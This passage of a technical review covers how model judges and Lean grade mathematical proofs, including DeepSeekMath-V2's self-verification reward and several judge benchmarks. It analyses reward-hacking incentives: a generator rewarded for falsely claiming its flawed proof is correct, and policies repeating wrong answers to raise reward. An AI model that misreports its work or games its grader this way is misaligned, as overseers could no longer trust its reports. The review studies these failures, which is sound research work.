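$$R_Y = s, \qquad R_Z = \bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

About three quarters of the possible reward is for the proof, and the rest is for a self-analysis that assesses the proof accurately and for valid reasons. The table shows the total reward when the format is right and meta-verification gives the self-analysis full marks.

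| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 1 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem still receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports that its proof fails, but receives nothing if it claims success. The reward is highest if it finds and fixes the faults before giving itself a score of 1. This gives the generator an incentive to check its work during the long reasoning before its final response.

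But the reward compares the generator's self-assessment with the verifier's score, not with whether the proof is actually correct. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, the generator receives 1.00 if it misses the error too. If the generator identifies the error and gives its proof a 0, it receives at most 0.76. The formula therefore encourages false claims of correctness when the verifier has missed an error.

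### Labels without human graders

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labeled proofs to keep up. This was the retraining burden that DeepSeek had cited against learned rewards in January. Experts at first worked from several verifier analyses per proof, which pointed them to possible faults. Shao and colleagues then automated the labeling as follows:

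1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

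In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no agreement rate.

Repeated checking works well for faults that the verifier detects only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Extra analyses do not help if the verifier never detects the fault, perhaps because it wrongly accepts the lemma on which the proof rests. Every analysis then passes the proof, and the fourth rule labels it 1. The next verifier trains on that label, so the procedure can reinforce errors as well as correct them.

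### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the researchers ran a large search with the final generator, which both wrote and verified the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof. Each round selected the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring analyses that reported faults. The model wrote a revised proof from each of these 512 pairs and added it to the pool. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

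| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reached the gold-medal standard. On the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from a team at Google DeepMind. The model did better than DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half and was competitive with it on the advanced half, although it did not solve many of the hardest problems.

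Other results in the paper rely on grades from the model's own verifier. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, the generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics, according to the final verifier's grades. Only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of this verifier, so the comparison favors it. The same verifier graded an experiment on 31 shortlisted IMO problems, in which the generator revised each proof up to seven times. Average scores rose with the number of revisions, and the proofs that the generator itself rated best scored well above the average. These results show that the generator could earn high grades from the verifier and predict which proofs would get them, but they don't show how often either model judged proofs correctly.

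### Errors that the generator and verifier could share

The generator and verifier were closely related. In each round of training, the generator started from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the abilities of both. In the final search, a single model wrote, criticized, revised and selected the proofs. It could easily misread a problem in the same way when writing a proof and when checking it. It could also accept a false lemma in both roles, overlook the same special case, or accept a familiar step whose conditions do not hold. Even separate models share many of their errors, as Gupta and Joshi's survey showed.

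The paper's best test of shared errors is the experts' grading of the competition proofs. The search could produce thousands of candidates for a problem and kept those the verifier scored highest. If the verifier had an easily exploited weakness, this selection should have exposed it, much as larger pools did for Cobbe and colleagues. Yet the experts accepted complete proofs for 20 of the 24 competition problems, and each of these proofs had passed all 64 of its analyses. Shao and colleagues report that the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs for the problems it did not fully solve. This is good evidence that self-verification works on competition problems.

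The sample is too small to show that false accepts are rare, though. If 14% of the proofs that pass all 64 analyses were wrong, 20 in a row would still be right about one time in twenty. The experts also graded only the best proof for each problem. A more direct test would have them grade a random sample of all the proofs that the verifier had scored 1, to measure the verifier's precision. The sample should include proofs by unrelated models, because any errors the verifier shares with its own generator would lower its precision especially on that generator's proofs.

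Shao and colleagues consider self-verification especially important for open problems, which have no known solution to compare against. Competition results are weaker evidence of how well a verifier would work on these problems. Competition statements are known to be provable and have fairly short solutions, so a strong model produces many correct proofs. On an open problem, the statement may be false and nearly all attempts may be wrong, so a verifier with the same rate of false accepts would be right much less often when it accepts a proof.

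### What DeepSeek and others did next

After this result, DeepSeek added a learned reward for proofs but kept rule-based rewards for problems where rules work. The main model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) still learned reasoning tasks from rule-based outcome rewards. For general tasks, a model judge graded responses against criteria written for each prompt. Only an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, added the proof data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, it revised a proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit on revisions. It scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 102 of 126 on the 2025 CMO, both gold-medal scores.

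DeepSeek relied more heavily on learned judges in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer used reward models that output only a number. Simple rules or tests were still enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself graded responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved its grading along with its other abilities. The researchers say this made the scores highly robust and reduced the need for human labels, but they do not report error rates. Since the policy and the judge are now the same network, they may share errors on many tasks besides proofs.

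DeepSeek-V4 also uses self-verification without relying on it for the final decision. In its most intensive mathematical test, the model wrote solutions in ordinary language and discarded those that failed its own checks. A second process used the remaining solutions to guide Lean proofs, and an answer counted only if comparator, Lean's strictest checking program, accepted it. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam problems. If self-verification accepts a wrong solution, it wastes computing time but cannot cause a wrong proof to be certified. If it rejects a good one, a useful idea can still be lost. DeepSeek used Lean here to test a finished model, whereas the reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 came from the learned verifier alone.

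Other groups have adopted parts of the method with more outside evidence. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter verifier trained with a meta-verification reward, which measures how well each analysis agrees with an expert's findings on the same proof. DeepSeek's automated rounds had no expert findings for the new proofs. The AdvancedMathBench system accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it, and it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, with an F1-type score of 82.1. Here too, requiring agreement increases the risk of rejecting sound proofs. If each pass independently rejected 5% of them, eight passes together would reject about a third. *LeanPRM* (2026) replaces human step labels with labels derived from Lean, and a small verifier trained on the Lean labels marked steps more accurately than one trained on PRM800K.

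## Model judges of written proofs compared with human graders

Most written proofs have no formal version, so researchers cannot use Lean to check whether a model judge graded them correctly. Instead, they compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. DeepSeek did this for one system on 24 competition problems. Larger studies cover many judges and thousands of proofs, and also measure how often the experts disagree with each other.

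### Grading 5,062 proofs by hand

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen graders, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection, marked each proof as correct or incorrect and explained why. Written guidelines specified how large an omission a correct proof could contain. After several hundred proofs, the graders also saw a list of possible faults from OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. These lists could have pulled their grades toward the model's, but o4-mini's verdicts agreed with theirs about as often before the change as after it.

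Two graders marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904, \qquad p\approx 0.05.$$

The true error rate may be higher, because two people can overlook the same subtle mistake.

The best judges came close to this level of agreement. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when taking the majority of five verdicts, compared with 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.4% for GPT-4.1. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only about 95% of them, and GPT-5's own error rate would be about 6%. The 89.3% score has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5 or a single human grader is better. On 560 proofs for the undergraduate Putnam competition, agreement fell to 83.6%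 for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The corpus also shows that the gap between right answers and valid proofs varies a lot between models. On 112 problems from contests that ask only for an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30, to 59.5%. The models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

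### How the prompt changes the verdict

A judge's error rates depend on its instructions as well as the model. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. Under the general prompt, the judge must review each step and stop at the first error. The corpus prompt, from Dekoninck and colleagues' project, describes minor and serious faults, and the judge must accept a proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points. Under the strict prompt, the judge must act as a verifier and not a solver, and accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

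The researchers tested these prompts on 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions, few of which were correct. They also tested them on solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers, choosing equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each problem. They graded this second set by final answer alone. The table gives precision and recall for majority votes of five.

| Judge | Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Answers: precision | Answers: recall |
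|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Strict | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | Corpus | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Corpus | 46.3% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strict | 94.1% | 45.1% | 94.6% | 2.0% |

With the corpus prompt, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted nearly every correct proof, but more than half of the proofs it accepted were wrong. With the strict prompt, 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it rejected more than half of all correct proofs. A judge's published precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

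Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B on the corpus by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the human verdict. Its precision on proofs more than doubled, from 22.9% to 54.0%, with little loss of recall. On final answers, precision rose by only two points, which is within the run-to-run variation. The trained judge rejected about five in six of the solutions with right answers, though some of these may have been rightly rejected for bad reasoning. But 37% of the solutions it accepted had a wrong answer, so their reasoning could not have been valid.

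The researchers suspect that the training mostly taught the judge to be stricter and to notice stylistic faults such as missing justifications, without making it better at mathematics. The table supports this, because the judge's four figures after reinforcement learning are close to those of the untrained judge with the strict prompt, which is only a few sentences long. However, the researchers trained only one fairly small model on about 3,000 proofs, and they expect more and harder examples to help. Their reward also depended only on the verdict, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier had to give valid reasons as well.

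A problem's subject and a proof's style can help predict the human grade. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule matched 65.1% of the human labels on the corpus's test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than most, separate the parts of a proof with hyphens. Mahdavi and colleagues put the baseline at 53.2%, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the test proofs are correct, in which case rejecting everything would score 64%, only slightly below the rule's score. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each problem and proof reached 75.3%, well above either baseline and above Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%. These clues don't help on the balanced answer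 set, where a judge that used only the type of problem or the model's style would have a precision of 50%.

### Generous grades in university mathematics

Competition problems come with official solutions and a shared standard for completeness. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead covers ten fields of university mathematics, from analysis to graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs using a rubric for each problem.

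The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-accept rate of the judges, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected about 9% of those they had passed. The experts had also passed about five in six of the proofs it accepted. If they had passed only one proof in ten overall, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 21%.

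DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. It accepted 39.6% of the bad proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones. The judges' errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted proofs that didn't write out familiar steps in contour integration, while the judges marked them down.

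A second rubric, which penalized advanced theorems used without proof, hardly changed the grades. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67. Mahdavi and colleagues found large prompt effects, but their strict prompt changed how serious a gap had to be for a proof to fail, while the second rubric changed which theorems a student could use. The models also differed, so it isn't clear that a stricter prompt would change GPT-5.2 Pro's grades as much as it changed GPT-OSS-120B's.

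### Credit for error messages and irrelevant proofs

Some of the generous grades went to responses with no relevant mathematics. When a model timed out, its response sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. The experts gave these responses a 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, and explained one grade as credit for "including the correct problem context and formatting". Gonzalez and colleagues required each judge to give its score before explaining it, so the explanation may not describe how the judge arrived at the grade.

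GPT-5.2 Pro, acting as judge, also gave 0.25 to proofs of unrelated statements. One problem asked about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, but the response argued that a different problem was computationally hard. Another response answered a question on Venn diagrams with a proof about infinite graphs.

None of these grades is a pass, so they do not count as false accepts in the benchmark. They would still be harmful as rewards in GRPO training, which scales rewards by their spread within a group. If one of eight attempts receives 0.25 for an error message and the other seven receive 0, that attempt gets the same advantage as a perfect proof would in its place.

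The model judges also graded poorly when the statement to be proved was false. In one algebra problem, a response "proved" the false statement by claiming that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in x and y has a single generator, although the ideal generated by x and y does not. The experts gave such attempts 0 or slightly more, but nearly all the leading judges gave them 0.9, a pass. The problem on spanning trees asked for a proof of an equivalence that holds in only one direction, and some models found a counterexample to the other direction. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as accurate but gave the response only 0.75 because it had not proved what the problem asked for. A policy trained on these grades would learn to offer a proof of any statement it is given, even a false one.

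Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with a higher density of mathematical typesetting commands (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. These correlations account for about 3% of the variation in scores, and part of that may be legitimate if better proofs contain more formulas. Formatting is therefore a minor part of the problem in these data, and it explains little of GPT-5.2 Pro's leniency.

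### Errors that the judge would also make

Some errors are hard for a model judge to detect because it would make the same errors itself. One graph theory task was to construct the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing, and it should have as many regions as the original has vertices. This fails if the original is not connected. For example, two isolated points have a single region around them, so the dual is one point with one region, not two. All five models left out the condition that the graph must be connected, and the experts gave each proof 0.5. A Claude judge gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its structure.

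Dekoninck and colleagues tested for this blindness by having four models judge their own and one another's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each less accurate on their own proofs than on any other model's. o3's accuracy on its own proofs was 76.9%. Qwen3-235B did not show this pattern. The differences are modest, given margins of error of about five points. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favoritism toward proofs from the judge's own model family once they controlled for the experts' scores. The largest effect, for Gemini 3.0 Pro grading its own proofs, was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

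A model judge can accept flawed proofs even when it is stronger than the model that wrote them. Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS-120B had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41, an accuracy of 85%, but accepted the other seven. Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

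### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer judges do well when they have a reference solution and only need to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested five models on 200 expert-graded proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 71.5%. Two much cheaper open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did no worse than these two. GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.0016 per proof, about a hundredth as much as Claude.

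Grayzel then combined three cheap judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs, about a third of which were good. A majority vote had a precision of 74.4% and a recall of 91.2%. Requiring all three to accept raised precision to 85.5% and lowered recall to 77.7%, so about one in seven accepted proofs was still wrong.

Assigning partial credit is harder than judging whether a proof is correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems, each meant to lose a chosen number of points. They measured agreement on the resulting 48 solutions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Two human graders reached 0.76. In the main comparison of 14 models, every model scored below 0.70 when given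 a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Model judges are often too lenient, but not always. With majority votes of 16, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few, and Grayzel also found it strict.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the bias with a different procedure. The model first writes a defense of each grade from 0 to 7. It then rates the fairness of one defense at a time, returning more often to grades whose defenses have scored well or been rated only a few times. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the average excess from 1.38 points to 0.34 and raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. The procedure needs a reference solution, so it would not help with a new theorem.

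A judge can also be right to reject a proof but wrong about where the error is. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested whether judges could find the first faulty step in proofs of olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the proof was correct in 88.3% of cases, but it got both the verdict and the location of any error right in only 72.3%. In about one case in six, it rejected a bad proof but pointed to the wrong step. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote the proofs, so this gap may not hold for proofs by stronger models.

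### How much human disagreement explains

Human graders are an imperfect standard, especially on a fine scale. The two graders in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same score out of 7 only 58% of the time, although 85% of their scores were within a point of each other. A model judge that differs from one expert by a point may therefore be no worse than a second expert. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a test also can't reliably rank several model judges that each match about 90% of them.

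But human grading errors are too rare to explain the model judges' leniency in university mathematics. If each of the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 11% of the proofs they failed would actually be good, and a perfect judge would appear to have a false-accept rate of 11%. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was 38.0% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 74.8%. A third expert settled disagreements, which should have kept the real share of wrong verdicts below 5%. Experts would also have little reason to disagree about an error message submitted in place of a proof.

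Human graders' mistakes are also easier to correct. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which a second reader can point out. Running a model judge repeatedly on the same proof helps less. Taking five verdicts instead of one raised GPT-5's agreement with the human labels by only 1.5 points.

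## Model judges tested directly against Lean

Researchers who compare model judges with human graders need experts to read every proof, and experts make mistakes. Lean can check thousands of proofs without a human reader. Two experiments from 2026 compare model judges with Lean on the same mathematics. In the first, model judges and Lean both graded answers to ordinary problems, and their grades were used as training rewards. In the second, model judges tried to tell valid Lean proofs from invalid ones, which Lean does mechanically.

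### Rewards without reference answers

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on problems without using the reference answers, so it cannot use a rule-based verifier. It takes the policy's most frequent answer to each problem and rewards that answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. Without the proof requirement, the policy could raise its reward by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer.

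The policy writes eight attempts at a problem, and a program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one. This top answer then goes through a pipeline of three models:

1. Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a translation model, writes up to eight Lean statements that combine the problem with the answer.
2. QwQ-32B compares these statements with the original and selects one that it considers faithful.
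3. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B makes up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement, and Lean checks them.

If Lean accepts a proof, each attempt with the top answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. If the pipeline produces no proof, a fallback reward applies.

The pipeline proves the answer from scratch and ignores the reasoning in the policy's attempts. A correct answer reached through a faulty argument therefore earns full reward, as it would from a rule-based verifier.

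For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same policies with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. This model accepted empty phrases in Zhao and colleagues' failed training run, where it had a reference answer. Here it receives only a question and an answer, so it has to solve the problem itself to judge whether the answer is right.

### A right answer that the judge rejected

One appendix shows both graders applied to the same problem. The task is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive numbers x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The submitted answer, 1152, is right. The numbers 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y are positive and add up to 72, so their product is largest when each is 24. Then x = 8 and y = 6, and the expression equals 8 · 6 · 24 = 1152.

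The judge replaced the expression with t(72 − 7t), where t was supposed to be x + y. This is invalid because t replaces the product xy in one factor and both x and y in the other. The judge then assumed "symmetry" between x and y, although their coefficients differ, and got x = y = 18/7. The expression is only about 357 there, and the judge wrongly rejected 1152.

The theorem in the Lean version is that 1152 is the supremum of the expression's values, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The proof shows that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152, then uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to rule out anything larger. The theorem is a little weaker than the question, since an expression may never reach its supremum, but the proof covers this point by showing that the expression reaches 1152.

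Chen and colleagues use the case to support their claim that a Lean proof has "zero false positives" once the statement has passed the earlier checks. But the judge's mistake was a false reject, so the example isn't evidence about false accepts. The Lean pipeline could easily have made a false accept on the same problem. If the translation had said only that the expression never exceeds the proposed answer, the prover could have proved that statement with 1200 as the answer.

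### Precision and recall of the two graders

Chen and colleagues measured both graders on the training problems. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show how many answers each grader would accept for every 100 right answers it receives.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% | 96 | 31 |
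| Lean pipeline | 84.5% | 88.0% | 88 | 16 |

The Lean pipeline accepts about half as many wrong answers as the judge, but it misses 12% of right answers, compared with 4% for the judge. Their F1 scores are close, at 86.2 for the pipeline and 84.8 for the judge.

Lean's kernel is sound, but about 15% of the answers that the pipeline accepts are wrong because some formal statements do not match the problem. The only check for such mismatches is QwQ-32B, which is itself a model judge. Of the statements it passed, 87.7% were faithful on MATH500, and 80.1% and 82.1% were faithful on two outside test sets. An unfaithful statement can lead the pipeline to reward a wrong answer, but it does not always do so, since the statement may be unprovable or the answer may be right anyway.

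The phrase "zero false positives" is accurate for formal statements but wrong for the problems the policy is trying to solve, because a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning can still earn a reward. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues do make the guarantee conditional on a faithful translation. They also describe translation failures as conservative errors, because a failed translation leads to the fallback and not to a reward. That is true only when the translator produces nothing that Lean can read.

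Other researchers describe the same limit. *Magenta* (2026) presents a similar system and calls its output only "soft" because a learned judge compares the statements. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, report that numerical tests and other mechanical checks catch faulty statements that model judges miss.

In a separate comparison on MATH500, accuracy was 87.6% for the pipeline and 87.2% for a majority of four judge verdicts. For both graders, accuracy equals the share of right answers accepted, and the F1 score is exactly what perfect precision would give. Both can only happen if the test contained no wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show how often either grader would accept one.

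In the appendix on signal quality, Chen and colleagues vary the number of proof attempts. The pipeline accepts about 30% of right answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16, while precision stays around 85%. Policies trained with these different settings reached similar final accuracy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that precision matters most. But precision hardly varied, so the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a policy can learn well from a grader that misses many right answers.

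Precision can also stay constant while the pipeline accepts a growing share of the wrong answers. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter policy Qwen2.5-7B, the top answer was right for 50.9% of problems at the start and 67.9% at the last checkpoint. The pipeline accepted 53.0% and 70.7% of the top answers, respectively. If 15.5% of the accepted answers were wrong at both points, the pipeline accepted about one in six of the wrong top answers at the start and about one in three at the end. One would expect this increase if the policy learns to solve the properly translated problems while the mistranslated ones remain.

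By the reasoning in *Wrong the Same Way*, these mistranslations are probably still less harmful than a phrase that fools the judge on many problems, because each affects only one problem.

### When Lean finds no proof

If Lean accepts no proof, the top answer may be wrong, or the pipeline may have failed to translate or prove a correct one. Rewarding the top answer anyway would again reward the model for producing the same answer repeatedly. If seven of the eight attempts gave that answer, each would get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth would get −2.65. If every attempt got zero reward instead, the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

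Chen and colleagues' fallback, called ResZero, mildly penalizes the top answer and distributes rewards among the others. Let α be the share of attempts that gave the top answer. For each attempt i with a different answer, let zᵢ be the share of the other dissenting attempts that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of these values. The reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ gave the top answer,}\\[2pt] \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

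The constant c controls the penalty and was 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards in a group always add up to zero.

Suppose four attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. The top answer is 12, so α = 0.5. Each attempt that answered 15 agrees with two of the three other dissenters, so its z is 2/3. The attempt that answered 20 has a z of 0, so the average z of the four dissenters is 0.5. The table shows the resulting rewards, with the GRPO advantages in the last two columns.

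| Answer | Attempts | Fallback reward | Advantage without a proof | Advantage if Lean proves 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 | +1 |
| 15 | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 | −1 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 | −1 |

The fallback hardly changes the probability of the unproved answer in this example. It mainly encourages the second most common answer and discourages the rarest one, although there is no evidence about which is right. If 12 was right and the prover failed, the policy is learning to answer 15.

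The effect can be stronger when the policy is more confident. If seven attempts give the same answer and Lean finds no proof, the one attempt with a different answer receives a reward of less than 0.01. Because the spread of the rewards is also tiny, that attempt still gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one with a proved answer.

At a recall of 88%, the top answer would have been right in about 13% of fallback cases at the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run and about 28% at the last checkpoint. The fallback would therefore have been more harmful per use later in training, but it was needed for fewer problems (29.3%, down from 47.0% at the start).

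When the top answer was wrong, all eight attempts were wrong about 78% to 85% of the time, so there was usually no right answer to encourage. The fallback probably helps by keeping the policy's answers varied, which makes a right one more likely to appear later. Policies trained with JURY-RL kept producing many different answers per problem, while policies rewarded for the majority answer quickly settled on one.

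### Training with the judge, Lean and true answers

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks in the paper's main results.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Model judge | 37.3% | 31.4% | 43.8% |
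| Lean, with zero as the fallback | 36.1% | 31.1% | 45.7% |
| Lean, with ResZero (JURY-RL) | 39.1% | 32.8% | 46.9% |
| True answers | 38.7% | 32.0% | 48.4% |

JURY-RL beat the judge on all three models, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. It performed about as well as training with true answers, scoring higher on the two smaller models and lower on the largest.

A second table in the paper gives different averages for what should be the same five benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL scores 48.1% in this table and training on true answers scores 46.6%, the reverse of their order in the main results. The main results average several attempts at each problem, while the second table reports "pass@1", which can mean a single attempt. The appendices do not break these pass@1 averages down by benchmark, so readers cannot trace the difference. JURY-RL leads the judge in both tables, and its lead is larger in the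 second, at 3.5 to 4.0 points. The ICML abstract's claim that JURY-RL matches training on true answers is fair, but the data do not support a claim that it is better on single attempts.

The appendices do support the averages for repeated attempts, which count a problem as solved if any of 4 to 16 attempts is right. On Qwen2.5-7B, JURY-RL reached 64.0%, compared with 62.5% for training on true answers and 54.0% for training with the judge. The untrained model scored 56.8%. Training with the judge therefore reduced the range of problems the model could solve with repeated attempts, even though it made single attempts more accurate. Small gaps in these averages mean little, since each AIME benchmark has 30 problems and one extra solution adds 3.3 points to its score.

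The experiment doesn't show how much of JURY-RL's advantage over the judge comes from Lean and how much from the better fallback, because no run combined the judge with ResZero. When Chen and colleagues kept the Lean check but used zero as the fallback, the policy did slightly worse than the judge-trained one on both smaller models and better only on Qwen2.5-7B. A bad fallback could also erase Lean's benefit. When the researchers rewarded the top answer without a proof, both Qwen models ended up solving none of the AIME problems.

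Lean was also slower than the judge. A training step took about 100 seconds without a grader. At the start of training, the Lean pipeline added about 200 seconds and the judge about 80. The pipeline stores its verdicts, so the extra time shrinks as the policy repeats earlier answers. But if the pipeline accepts a wrong answer once, it will reward that answer each time the policy repeats it.

### Judging Lean proofs without running Lean

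Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, removed the translation step from the comparison. Their statements and proofs are already in Lean, so Lean's verdict settles whether a proof is valid, and the test measures how well a model can predict it by reading. The benchmark contains 250 pairs, each with a valid proof and a faulty response to the same theorem. The theorems come from miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems with Lean statements. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of fault:

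- **Minimal change:** a valid proof with one small alteration. For example, a proof that a < c from a < b and b < c may use the two assumptions in the wrong order.
- **Misleading comments:** a failed proof by a theorem-proving model, with added comments that justify its steps.
- **Python code:** a program that tries to solve the problem, in place of a Lean proof.
- **Typical mistake:** a proof with an error that language models often make, such as citing the wrong lemma.
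- **Long faulty proof:** an elaborate argument with many intermediate steps that fails somewhere.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the faulty material, including the misleading comments. Except for the Python programs, every faulty response had to be readable by Lean but fail its check, and a filter removed trivial errors.

Ulusan and colleagues tested 26 models on pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid, in two ways. In the pointwise test, the model scores each proof separately and succeeds if the valid one gets the higher score. In the pairwise test, it compares the two proofs directly and must choose the valid one in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both tests, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise, though it may have had an advantage in recognizing errors it wrote itself.

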